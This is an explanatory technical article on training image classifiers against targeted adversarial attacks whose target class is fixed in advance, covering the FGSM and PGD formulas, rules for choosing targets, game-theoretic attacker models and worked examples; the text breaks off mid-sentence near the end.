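# Training Classifiers Against Targeted Adversarial Attacks Fixed in Advance

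## What is a targeted attack, and what does it mean to fix the target in advance?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well, but a very slight change to the picture can often make a network return a wrong label. A picture altered to do this is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known one, in which researchers added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda. A network called GoogLeNet had labelled the original photograph correctly, but it labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

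The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared 16 models under 15 attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, and the adversarially trained models were the most robust.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example to make the network output one chosen wrong label, such as "gibbon", rather than any wrong label, as in an untargeted attack. Fixing the target in advance means choosing that label, or a rule for choosing it, before computing the example. A developer can do the same when generating training examples, and the network is then trained against some mistakes and perhaps not others. The discussion below covers how much robustness this gives compared with training against any mistake.

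### Logits, losses and margins

For a problem with K classes, the network computes K scores z_1, …, z_K, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in question. For an input x with true label y it is

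L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

In a made-up case with three classes, a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for airplane. The probabilities are then 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the loss on the true label is 0.35. Computing the loss on a wrong label instead gives 1.35 for dog and 3.35 for airplane. The margin of a wrong class is its logit minus the true class's logit, here −1 for dog and −3 for airplane. The classifier makes an error when any margin is positive.

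### The two attacks side by side

The attacker can change the image only within a perturbation budget, ε. Most work on adversarial training measures the change by its largest entry (the L∞ norm), so the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. Other work counts the altered pixels (L0) or measures the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2).

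The cheapest attack needs a single gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

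x^(k+1) = Proj( x^(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x^(k), y)) )

Under the L∞ budget, Proj resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an early version of the attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, with steps of one brightness level and ten steps at ε = 8. Later versions usually start from a random point inside the budget.

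Both formulas are untargeted. For a chosen target class t, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set the targeted one-step formula next to the untargeted one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The targeted attack uses the target label t in place of the true label y, and a minus sign in place of the plus. It therefore lowers the loss for one wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The same two changes turn untargeted PGD into targeted PGD.

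How much this matters depends on the number of classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits:

∇ₓ L(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

An untargeted step therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises every wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. In the cat example, dog gets about seven times the weight of airplane, so the untargeted attack already favours the most probable wrong class. A step targeted at airplane instead raises the airplane logit and lowers the others, cat the most and dog less. With only two classes, lowering one probability raises the other, so the two formulas give the same step.

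PGD can maximize the largest margin instead of the cross-entropy, and the choice has some effect on the result. If the network is so confident that p_y rounds to 1, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls, even when an adversarial example is close by. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found the two losses about equally effective on most models. Croce and Hein ran an improved PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness and measured an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 49.5% with the margin. The two findings need not conflict, because a minority of models with vanishing gradients could account for the gap in the averages.

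*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats every attack as targeted and lets the set of acceptable targets vary. A targeted attack then has one label in its set, and an untargeted attack has all the wrong labels. Any example that reaches a chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success, but an untargeted success often misses the chosen label. A perfect attacker confined to one target could therefore never cause more errors than a perfect attacker free to use any wrong label. Real attacks are imperfect searches, though, and Gowal and colleagues report that searching the targets one at a time often finds errors that a single untargeted search misses. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled as a minimum test for new defences, combines two untargeted attacks with two targeted ones. Each targeted attack tries nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10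 are all the wrong ones.

### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which most later papers state it. Write θ for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The aim is

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

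where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted change that does most damage. The outer minimum is the training: find weights for which even that change does little. The attraction of the formula is the guarantee that comes with it. If the inner maximum is small for an input, then no permitted perturbation of that input gives a large loss, whichever method an attacker might use to look for one.

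Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD serves as an approximation. To support its use, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledge that there may still be rare points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not reach.

With a targeted attack, the inner step picks the δ that minimises L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss on the target, while the outer step still minimises L(θ, x + δ, y), the loss on the true label. Because the two steps optimise different losses, this is strictly speaking no longer a min-max problem. The targeted δ is still a permitted perturbation, so the loss it causes on the true label is at most the original inner maximum and may be well below it. A network can thus reach a low training loss against its one target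 while a perturbation towards another class still defeats it. Untargeted PGD also falls short of the maximum, but only because its search is imperfect, whereas a fixed target would leave a shortfall even if the search were perfect.

### Five rules for picking the target

The simplest rule is to give every input the same target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) mention a malware author who modifies a file so that a detector classifies it as benign. For that attacker, the target is always "benign". If the detector has only two labels, the attack on a malware file is the same with or without a target, so the rule restricts the attacker only when there are three or more. Inputs that already belong to the target class need an exception, because for them the target would be the correct label.

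A table assigns a target to each true class. Carlini and Wagner illustrate their attacks this way on ten-class data. The target for class l is class l + 1, and the target for the last class is the first, so the attack tries to make the classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0.

The target can also be a random class. Dong and colleagues picked one for each test image, uniformly from all the classes except the true one.

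In their physical-world experiments, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least likely class, which is the class the network gives the lowest probability for an image. They did this because ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has many classes that are similar. An untargeted attack there tends to make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they found uninteresting, whereas the least likely class for a dog might be an airplane.

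The opposite choice is the most confusing class, the wrong class that the network comes closest to predicting. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) trains on one-step attacks aimed at this class. In the cat example above, the most confusing class is dog and the least likely is airplane.

These rules differ in what they fix in advance. With a constant class or a table, the developer can write down the target of every training image before the network has any weights. The same is true of a random class if the developer draws it once and keeps it. If the developer redraws it at each step, only the distribution is fixed, though the target still does not depend on the model. The least likely and most confusing classes are fixed only as rules, because the class itself depends on the network's current predictions, which change during training. Kurakin and colleagues generate their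 ImageNet training examples from the current state of the network, so an image whose target is "airplane" early in training may have a different target later. Under the most-confusing rule, the target is also likely to change because, once training has lowered the dog logit for a cat image, another class may become the runner-up and replace dog as the target.

### Fixing the goal is not fixing the perturbation

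"Fixed in advance" could also suggest that the attacker prepares the altered pixels beforehand. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to natural photographs changes the label a state-of-the-art network gives most of them, and that the pattern carries over to other networks. In this kind of attack, the attacker computes the pattern once and reuses it.

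In a targeted attack with a fixed target, only the goal stays the same. The attacker still uses the model's gradients to compute a new perturbation for every image, and in adversarial training the developer recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. Dong and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a similar list. In those terms, a fixed target restricts the attacker's goal but not their knowledge of the model or their perturbation budget.

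### Easy targets and hard ones

Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures. In the average case, they pick the target at random among the wrong classes. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and keep the one that took the least change, and in the worst case they keep the one that took the most. These names take the attacker's point of view, so their best case corresponds to the defender's worst case, which the inner maximum above represents.

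The table gives the average size of the change that their own attacks needed on undefended networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Data and measure of change | Easiest target (best case) | Random target (average case) | Hardest target (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
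| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

On CIFAR-10, reaching the hardest class takes about twice the L∞ change and three times the L2 change needed to reach the easiest. That L∞ change, 0.019, is still well inside the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The standard budget is therefore typically large enough to reach any class on an undefended network, and the choice of target limits the attacker only after training has made the network's predictions harder to change. The spread is wider with more classes. On ImageNet, the L2 change was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class.

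### Two ways to count a success

Suppose that a targeted attack on 100 correctly classified images causes the model to classify 30 as the target class and 25 as some other wrong class, while the other 45 are still classified correctly. The attack's success rate is 30% if success means reaching the target and 55% if it means causing any error. Papers use both counts. Carlini and Wagner count only images that reach the target. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) does the same, and calls an image that lands on a different wrong class "semi-successful". Kurakin and colleagues, in their ImageNet training work, report the model's accuracy under a targeted attack, which counts every error. Dong and colleagues define the untargeted success rate as a share of the images that the model originally classified correctly, and the targeted rate as a share of all images.

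The attacker's loss function can favour either causing any error or making the classifier predict the target. Gowal and colleagues raise the target's logit relative to the true class's, using the margin z_t − z_y. Once that margin is positive, the classifier must be wrong, but a third class may have a higher logit than both. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the target's logit with the largest other logit, so their condition holds only when the target's logit is at least as high as every other class's.

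Weak attacks can cause errors on far more images than they push to the target class. Carlini and Wagner ran the one-step gradient sign attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using whatever budget worked best. The untargeted attack caused an error on every image, but the targeted version reached a randomly chosen class on only 2% of images and the least likely class on none. Kurakin and colleagues aimed the same kind of one-step attack at the least likely class on their own, normally trained Inception v3. At a budget of 8 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2%, so the network misclassified most of the images, although the attack probably reached its target on very few. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, always counts any misclassification as an error, so it can be low even when the attack rarely reaches its target.

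## What does a fixed target assume about the opponent?

Training a classifier against a fixed target prepares it for an unusual opponent who knows the network's weights and computes the best perturbation for every image, but never reconsiders which mistake to aim for.

Some real attackers need a particular kind of wrong answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to enter a secure building by fooling its face recognition. The system has to recognise them as a person with access, so being mistaken for a stranger does not help. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker with a looser goal, who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs the copyright filter not to recognise it, so any wrong answer will do.

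### What a perfect attacker could achieve

Part of the difference between these opponents follows from the definitions. Take a trained network and keep its weights as they are. An ideal untargeted attack finds an error within the perturbation budget whenever one exists. An ideal attack on target t finds the permitted perturbation with the largest margin, m_t = z_t − z_y. Errors count as they do for robust accuracy, and the argument leaves out exact ties between logits. Write err(U) for the error rate under the ideal untargeted attack and err(τ) for the error rate when a target rule τ picks the target. Then, for every rule,

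err(τ) ≤ err(U)

To prove this, take an input that the network gets wrong under the targeted attack. The attack used a permitted perturbation, so at least one perturbation within the budget causes an error, and the ideal untargeted attack will also find one. The proof works for any rule, including rules that depend on the network's predictions, and it does not require the targeted attack to be ideal.

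The two rates are equal if the rule picks the best target for each input. Suppose an untargeted perturbation δ′ makes the network predict the wrong class j. Then m_j is positive at x + δ′. An attack that maximises m_j over all permitted perturbations reaches a value at least as high, so the network is wrong there as well. In symbols,

max over δ of max over j of m_j(x + δ) = max over j of max over δ of m_j(x + δ)

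where j runs over the wrong classes, and both sides are positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove this for any classifier and use it to argue that attacker and defender should optimise different objectives. The best target can differ from one input to the next, so a constant class reaches equality only if attacking it happens to cause an error on every vulnerable input.

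With two classes, the attacks take the same gradient steps because both losses depend on the margin of the only wrong class, t:

L(x, y) = log(1 + exp(m_t)) and L(x, t) = log(1 + exp(−m_t))

Raising the loss on the true label and lowering the loss on the target both mean raising m_t, so targeted and untargeted PGD follow the same path from the same starting point.

With more than two classes, the ideal targeted attack's guarantee depends on maximising a margin. An attack that minimises the target's cross-entropy can miss an error, even with perfect optimisation. For example, one permitted perturbation might give the target a probability of 0.45 and the true class 0.55, while another gives the target 0.40 and the true class and a third class 0.30 each. The attack would select the first perturbation, although only the second causes an error.

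Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, meaning that an attacker who can reach any chosen class can also cause an error, while an attacker who can cause some error may be unable to choose which. This is compatible with the inequality, which ranks attacks by how many inputs the network gets wrong rather than by what the attacker can accomplish. Carlini and Wagner also describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result, which agrees with the equality above.

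*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) notes the conflicting views and concludes from its tests that untargeted attacks are stronger. A Carlini and Wagner L2 attack with random targets lowered the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier by less than one percentage point from 84.3%, while the untargeted version lowered it to below 9%. The untargeted version's greater success fits the inequality, but the size of the gap is hard to believe. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on undefended networks, their attacks reached the target on every image, which would leave accuracy close to zero. The targeted runs in the 2021 paper probably failed for some reason other than the choice of target.

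### An example with three classes

A small made-up classifier shows how much the choice of target can matter. The input has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and the logits are

A = x1, B = x2, C = −x1 − x2

The input is (1, 0.6), its true class is A, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.25.

| Attack | Input after the attack | Logits of A, B, C | Prediction | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
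| None | (1, 0.6) | 1, 0.6, −1.6 | A | 0.56 |
| Target B | (0.75, 0.85) | 0.75, 0.85, −1.6 | B (error) | 0.79 |
| Target C | (0.75, 0.35) | 0.75, 0.35, −1.1 | A (correct) | 0.60 |
| Untargeted gradient step | (0.75, 0.85) | 0.75, 0.85, −1.6 | B (error) | 0.79 |

The margin of B is x2 − x1, so the attack on B lowers x1 and raises x2. The margin of C is −2x1 − x2, so the attack on C lowers both. The gradient of the loss on the true label is about (−0.47, 0.34), so the untargeted step moves the input exactly as the attack on B does.

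Here the single step also finds the true maximum. The logits are linear in the input, so the loss is convex, and a convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner. The losses at the two corners not in the table are 0.53 and 0.38.

The attack on C raises C's margin only from −2.6 to −1.85, and B's margin stays at −0.4 because x1 and x2 fall by the same amount. An attacker aiming at C would need a budget of about 0.87 to cause an error, more than four times the 0.2 at which B ties with A. A developer who trained only against C would see a correct prediction and a loss barely above the clean one, and would have little reason to think this input vulnerable. The least-likely rule picks C as the target here, and the most-confusing rule picks B.

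### Random targets and the average over targets

If the rule instead picks B or C with equal probability, the expected loss is about 0.70 and the network is wrong half the time. Under the untargeted attack, the loss is 0.79 and the network is always wrong.

In game theory, a player who draws an action at random with set probabilities plays a mixed strategy. Mixing can help a player whose opponent would otherwise prepare for the move. An attacker who already has the finished network gains nothing from mixing, because the defender can no longer respond. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines the adversary's best response to a classifier as the attack that maximises the classifier's risk. The average risk over randomly drawn targets can at most equal that maximum.

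It can fall a long way short. If an error exists for some input, at least one of the K − 1 wrong classes is a target that finds it, so with ideal attacks

err(U) ≤ (K − 1) · err(random target)

If a CIFAR-10 network gets 2% of images wrong under a uniformly random target, its untargeted error could be anywhere from 2% to 18%, because each image has nine possible wrong targets. On ImageNet each image has 999, so the upper bound is 999 times the targeted error, which makes it nearly useless.

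If a developer redraws the target at every training step, the network eventually trains on attacks aimed at every class, which never happens with a constant target. But training still minimises the average loss over targets, and that average can be low even when attacks aimed at one target succeed almost every time.

Minimising the average is right if the developer does not know the attacker's goal and that goal does not depend on the network. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models this kind of uncertainty with several types of attacker, each with its own utility. The defender assigns a probability to each type and maximises average utility. Training on uniformly random targets resembles this, with K − 1 equally likely types, each wanting a different wrong class.

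The attacker in such a model need not choose at random. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), the attacker's decision appears random to the defender because the defender does not know how the attacker will act. A fixed set of probabilities does not describe an attacker who would accept any error, because that attacker chooses the target after looking at the network.

### Who moves first

Goodfellow thinks the order of moves largely determines how hard the defender's problem is. The defender usually wins if the attacker goes first, because the defender can then train on the attacks. An attacker who goes second can adapt to the defense, which Goodfellow in 2018 called the main reason the problem remained unsolved. Gilmer and colleagues explain that going second helps the defender because an attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs,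 and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them.

With a constant target or a table of targets, the attacker commits to a goal before the developer trains the network and chooses the perturbations afterwards. Because the perturbations depend on the network's weights, the developer has no fixed distribution of inputs to learn. However, the developer has the advantage of moving after the attacker has committed to a goal.

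The value of this advantage can be written down. Let e_t be 1 if the ideal attack towards class t causes an error on an input and 0 if it does not, with inputs that already belong to class t left unattacked. Write θ for the weights and E for the average over the data, as before. Then

max over t of min over θ of E[e_t] ≤ min over θ of max over t of E[e_t] ≤ min over θ of E[max over t of e_t]

On the left, the attacker announces one class and the developer trains against it. In the middle, the attacker sees the trained network and then picks one class for all inputs. On the right, the attacker picks a class separately for each input and, by the earlier equality, is as effective as an ideal untargeted attacker. Training against a constant target addresses the case on the left, but a real attacker doesn't have to commit to a class before training.

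An attacker who learns which target the developer trained against can switch to another by replacing one label in the attack's loss function, without needing a larger budget. In the three-class example, an attacker who learns that the developer prepared for C aims at B and causes an error. An attacker who doesn't know the target but has access to a ten-class network can attack a sample of images towards each class in turn and keep whichever class works best. How much the attacker gains depends on what else the training changed, since a network trained to resist one target may also become harder to push towards the others.

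Attacking is harder without access to the network. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and study how an attacker can learn enough about it to construct attacks. They present algorithms that reverse-engineer linear classifiers and demonstrate them on spam data. Keeping the trained target secret may therefore delay an attacker's switch to another target without preventing it.

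Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much a little knowledge of the defence helps an attacker. They treat an attack with access to the model, or the ability to query it, as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender (the leader) commits first and the attacker (the follower) responds after seeing that move. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares examples on a substitute model without seeing the real one, so the two sides in effect move at the same time.

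Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks in a study of 181 models. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by about 49 points more than those built on the best defended substitute. Against defended models, attacks built on even the worst defended substitute lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than those built on undefended ones. Knowing only whether a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker. All of the attacks were untargeted, so the experiment does not measure how much an attacker would gain by learning the trained target, but it is a reason not to rely on an opponent's ignorance.

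### Opponents with costs of their own

Spam-filtering researchers modelled opponents with fixed goals well before adversarial training became common for image networks. A spammer wants the filter to label a message as legitimate. With only two labels, the target is obvious, and these researchers concentrated on what an attack costs the spammer and what a success is worth.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give each player a separate utility. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets a message x past the filter and makes them only if

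cost of the changes < utility if x passes − utility if the filter catches x

In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for getting a message through and loses 1 for each word added, so the spammer will add up to 20 words. The usual perturbation budget for images is a cruder version, in which changes up to ε carry no penalty and larger ones are impossible.

Both players in this game know all the costs and the original filter. The spammer assumes the filter's designer has not anticipated an attack. The designer assumes the spammer has responded optimally to the original filter, and builds a new filter for that response. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the original filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the original filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

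These recoveries are large, but the new filter moves last, against a spammer who does not know it exists. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adding words each time. Once the filter had learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer switched to others. The filter then stopped penalizing the earlier words, and they became useful to the spammer again. The filter's utility alternated between two values and never settled. This spammer changes words, not the target class, but a developer who kept retraining against only the latest target class could end up in a similar cycle.

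In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the learner commits to a filter first. The sender sees it and alters future emails to minimise their own objective, which combines a loss on the filter's output with a penalty for changing the emails. The learner anticipates this response when choosing the filter.

Brückner and Scheffer object to the usual worst-case assumption that the sender wants whatever hurts the filter most. A fraudster wants profit, which conflicts with the learner's goal but isn't its exact opposite, so a learner who prepares for the worst case is often too pessimistic. They also warn that assuming both players move at once is safe only if the sender behaves rationally, the game has a single equilibrium, and the sender knows nothing about the filter. Spammers can break the last condition by probing the filter.

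In one version of their game, the sender's loss is the filter's spam score, whatever the email's true label. The sender therefore always pushes towards "not spam", which is effectively a constant target. In the worst-case version, the sender would also try to make legitimate emails look like spam.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, work with a version in which every training example carries both a true value y and the value z that the opponent wants the model to predict. For a linear model with weights w, the opponent changes x to the x̂ that minimises

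(wᵀx̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where γ sets the price of changing the input. The prediction then becomes (wᵀx + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ. This is a weighted average of the prediction on the original input and the value the opponent wants, and at α = 1 it lies halfway between them. The learner knows every z before choosing w, just as a developer who trains against a fixed target assumes that they know the attacker's goal.

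An opponent with costs may also decide not to attack. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), the adversary's best response is to always attack, never attack, or do either, depending on whether an attack yields a net gain. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) drops the assumption that the follower is fully rational.

Brückner and Scheffer tested whether modelling the sender's goal correctly helps. They trained filters on 400 emails at a time from four collections and tested them on later emails in date order. Their best version, which assumes the sender wants a low spam score for every email, did significantly better than the worst-case version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. However, the later emails were historical, so their senders were not responding to these filters. On the collection where they varied the amount of training data, the differences in accuracy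 shrank as the data grew. The result supports fixing the opponent's goal when the defender has good grounds for knowing it, as with spam. It gives less support for choosing one wrong class out of ten on CIFAR-10, where nothing about the task indicates which mistake an attacker would want.

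## How is a targeted attack used in training?

Training against a targeted attack keeps the ordinary training loop and changes the images that go into it. One update works like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their true labels.
2. Give each image a target class by the target rule. If the target is the true class, pick another.
3. Hold the weights still and perturb each image within the budget to lower the loss on its target, with a one-step attack or PGD.
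4. Discard the target and put the true label back on the altered image.
5. Compute the loss on the true labels and update the weights to lower it.

The developer then draws another batch and attacks the updated network. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) describes this loop, with targets drawn at random but weighted towards classes that the network often predicts wrongly.

Excluding the true class in step 2 matters because an attack aimed at that class lowers the loss on the true label and makes the image easier to classify. Drawing the target uniformly from all classes would select the true class for one image in ten on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the rate would be one in a thousand, and Kurakin and colleagues require only that the target be "unlikely to be the true class".

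It is easy to get the sign wrong in step 3. The algorithm in *FAIR-TAT* correctly minimises the loss on the target, but the paper's formula for targeted PGD has a plus sign where descent needs a minus. In the three-class example above, an attack on C with the wrong sign moves the input to (1.25, 0.85). The loss on the true label falls from 0.56 to 0.53, so the developer would train on an input slightly easier than the original.

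The target class is used to make the image, but step 4 labels the image with its true class. Using the target as the label would teach the network to make the mistake the attacker wants. Using the true label assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares this way of labelling to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. Unlike the standard method, Wang and Zhang's also moves some of the true label's weight to the wrong classes, but it gives the target class the smallest share.

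### What the network learns from an attacked image

The update depends on how the loss changes with each logit. The derivatives are the coefficients in Croce and Hein's gradient formula above:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 for the true class, and p_i for every other class

This gradient is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the true class's logit up by 1 − p_y and each wrong class's logit down by its probability. The target t does not appear in the formula. It affects the gradient only through the probabilities, which the network computes at the point x′ produced by the attack on t.

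The table applies this to the three-class example, where the true class is A. The last column gives the largest margin that an attack on B can reach after one update of all six weights with a learning rate of 0.1. Before the update, that margin is 0.10, so the attack causes a misclassification.

| Training input | Gradient on the logits of A, B, C | Largest margin of B after the update |
|---|---|---|
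| Original (1, 0.6) | (−0.43, 0.38, 0.04) | −0.002 |
| After the attack on C | (−0.45, 0.37, 0.09) | 0.03 |
| After the attack on B | (−0.55, 0.50, 0.04) | −0.03 |

The attack on C doubles the downward push on C, but the push on B is still about four times as large, because B remains the more probable mistake. Training against C therefore also makes B less likely, but it helps less than training against B, which removes the error in this one update. It even helps slightly less than training on the original input, because a linear classifier's weight update is proportional to the input and the attack on C has shrunk both coordinates. This result depends on the geometry of a made-up example, but it shows that training on an attacked image can help less than training on the clean one when the mistake that matters is not the one the attack targeted.

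The update also treats x′ as a constant, although an attack on the updated network might produce a different image. This usually does no harm for an exact untargeted attack. By Danskin's theorem, if a single perturbation attains the maximum loss, the gradient of that maximum is the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed. The theorem does not apply to a targeted x′, which does not maximise the loss that the update lowers. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tried smoother untargeted perturbations, which let the update account for how the attack changes with the network, but these perturbations regularised the network much less well than the gradient sign method did.

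### What a constant target does

Suppose that the developer attacks every non-airplane image in the CIFAR-10 training set towards "airplane". The analysis below follows from the gradient formula, not from experiments. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a constant target, altering photographs until the network AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", but only to demonstrate the attack.

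On an attacked image of any class other than airplane, the gradient of the loss with respect to the airplane logit is the airplane probability, so the update pushes that logit down. The push is stronger than on a clean image because the attack has made this probability as large as it can. On an airplane image, the gradient is the airplane probability minus 1, so the update pushes the logit up.

Most networks add a bias to each logit, a constant that training can raise or lower for all images at once. The airplane bias stops moving when the two pushes cancel, which happens when the average airplane probability over the training inputs equals the share of airplanes, one in ten. Write a for the average airplane probability on airplane images and b for the average on the attacked images of the other nine classes. Then

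0.1a + 0.9b = 0.1, so a = 1 − 9b

Airplane images get an average airplane probability of 0.82 if the attacks keep b at 0.02, but only 0.55 if they keep it at 0.05. No attack raises the airplane probability on clean images of the other classes, so its average there should be lower than b. A network trained this way should therefore predict "airplane" too rarely on clean data, mislabelling fewer other images as airplanes but missing more actual airplanes. The training does not deliberately raise the probability of any other mistake, such as labelling a cat a dog.

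One-step attacks could produce the opposite result. They move almost every pixel by the full budget, so the only unperturbed images during training are airplanes, and the network might learn to detect the perturbation instead of the object. It would then classify clean images of every class as airplanes. This problem is related to label leaking, in which a one-step attack reveals the true label to the network. A strong attack with many steps prevents it, because the attack would move back towards the original image if removing the perturbation raised the airplane probability. The developer can also prevent it by attacking airplane images towards some other class, or by including clean images of every class.

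### Computing the examples once or at every update

Szegedy and colleagues were among the first to train on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the original MNIST training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool, so the examples were not fixed in advance. Their attack is targeted because it searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, but they do not report which targets the pool used. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% using dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These errors were measured on clean digits, so they show that adversarial examples can improve ordinary accuracy but do not measure robustness.

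The search took a lot of computation, but the fast gradient sign method made it practical to compute new examples at every update. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used this method in training on MNIST and lowered the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The argument for recomputing the examples is that a stored set is just more training data, so the network can learn to classify those particular images correctly while nearby perturbations still cause errors. A result from the same paper indirectly supports this. A network trained on random noise of the same size, which does not depend on the network, still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack.

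The other result is that many-step targeted examples rarely fool a network other than the one they were made for. Kurakin and colleagues took examples that fooled one ImageNet network, with each pixel changed by at most 16 brightness levels, and tried them on others. Between 47% and 59% of the one-step untargeted examples fooled the second network, but only 9% to 15% of the many-step examples aimed at the least likely class did. A developer who stored many-step targeted examples from another network would therefore be training mostly on images that already cause no error. An earlier version of the same network is much more similar to the current one than a separately trained network is, so examples made a few updates ago probably still work better. Storing a pool of examples and replacing them regularly is therefore a reasonable compromise.

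On the adversarially trained MNIST network, however, examples computed from the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate, slightly more than the 17.9% from fresh ones. But that network had trained on fresh examples throughout, and a one-step attack may be poor at finding its remaining errors. Nobody in these experiments trained the same network both with and without recomputing the examples, so the results don't show how much robustness recomputing adds.

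### One step or many

A one-step attack finds a good perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Training can make the loss so uneven near each image that a single gradient points the wrong way. This is a form of gradient masking, and it leaves the network with little resistance to attacks other than the one it trained on. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, and it reached 74.5% accuracy under that attack at a budget of 8 levels. When they ran the attack for ten small steps, accuracy was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of a network with no defence. They also tried training on many-step examples and saw no benefit, though they thought much larger models might benefit.

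Both the starting point and the target affect whether one-step training fails like this. Wang and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with seven steps of untargeted PGD.

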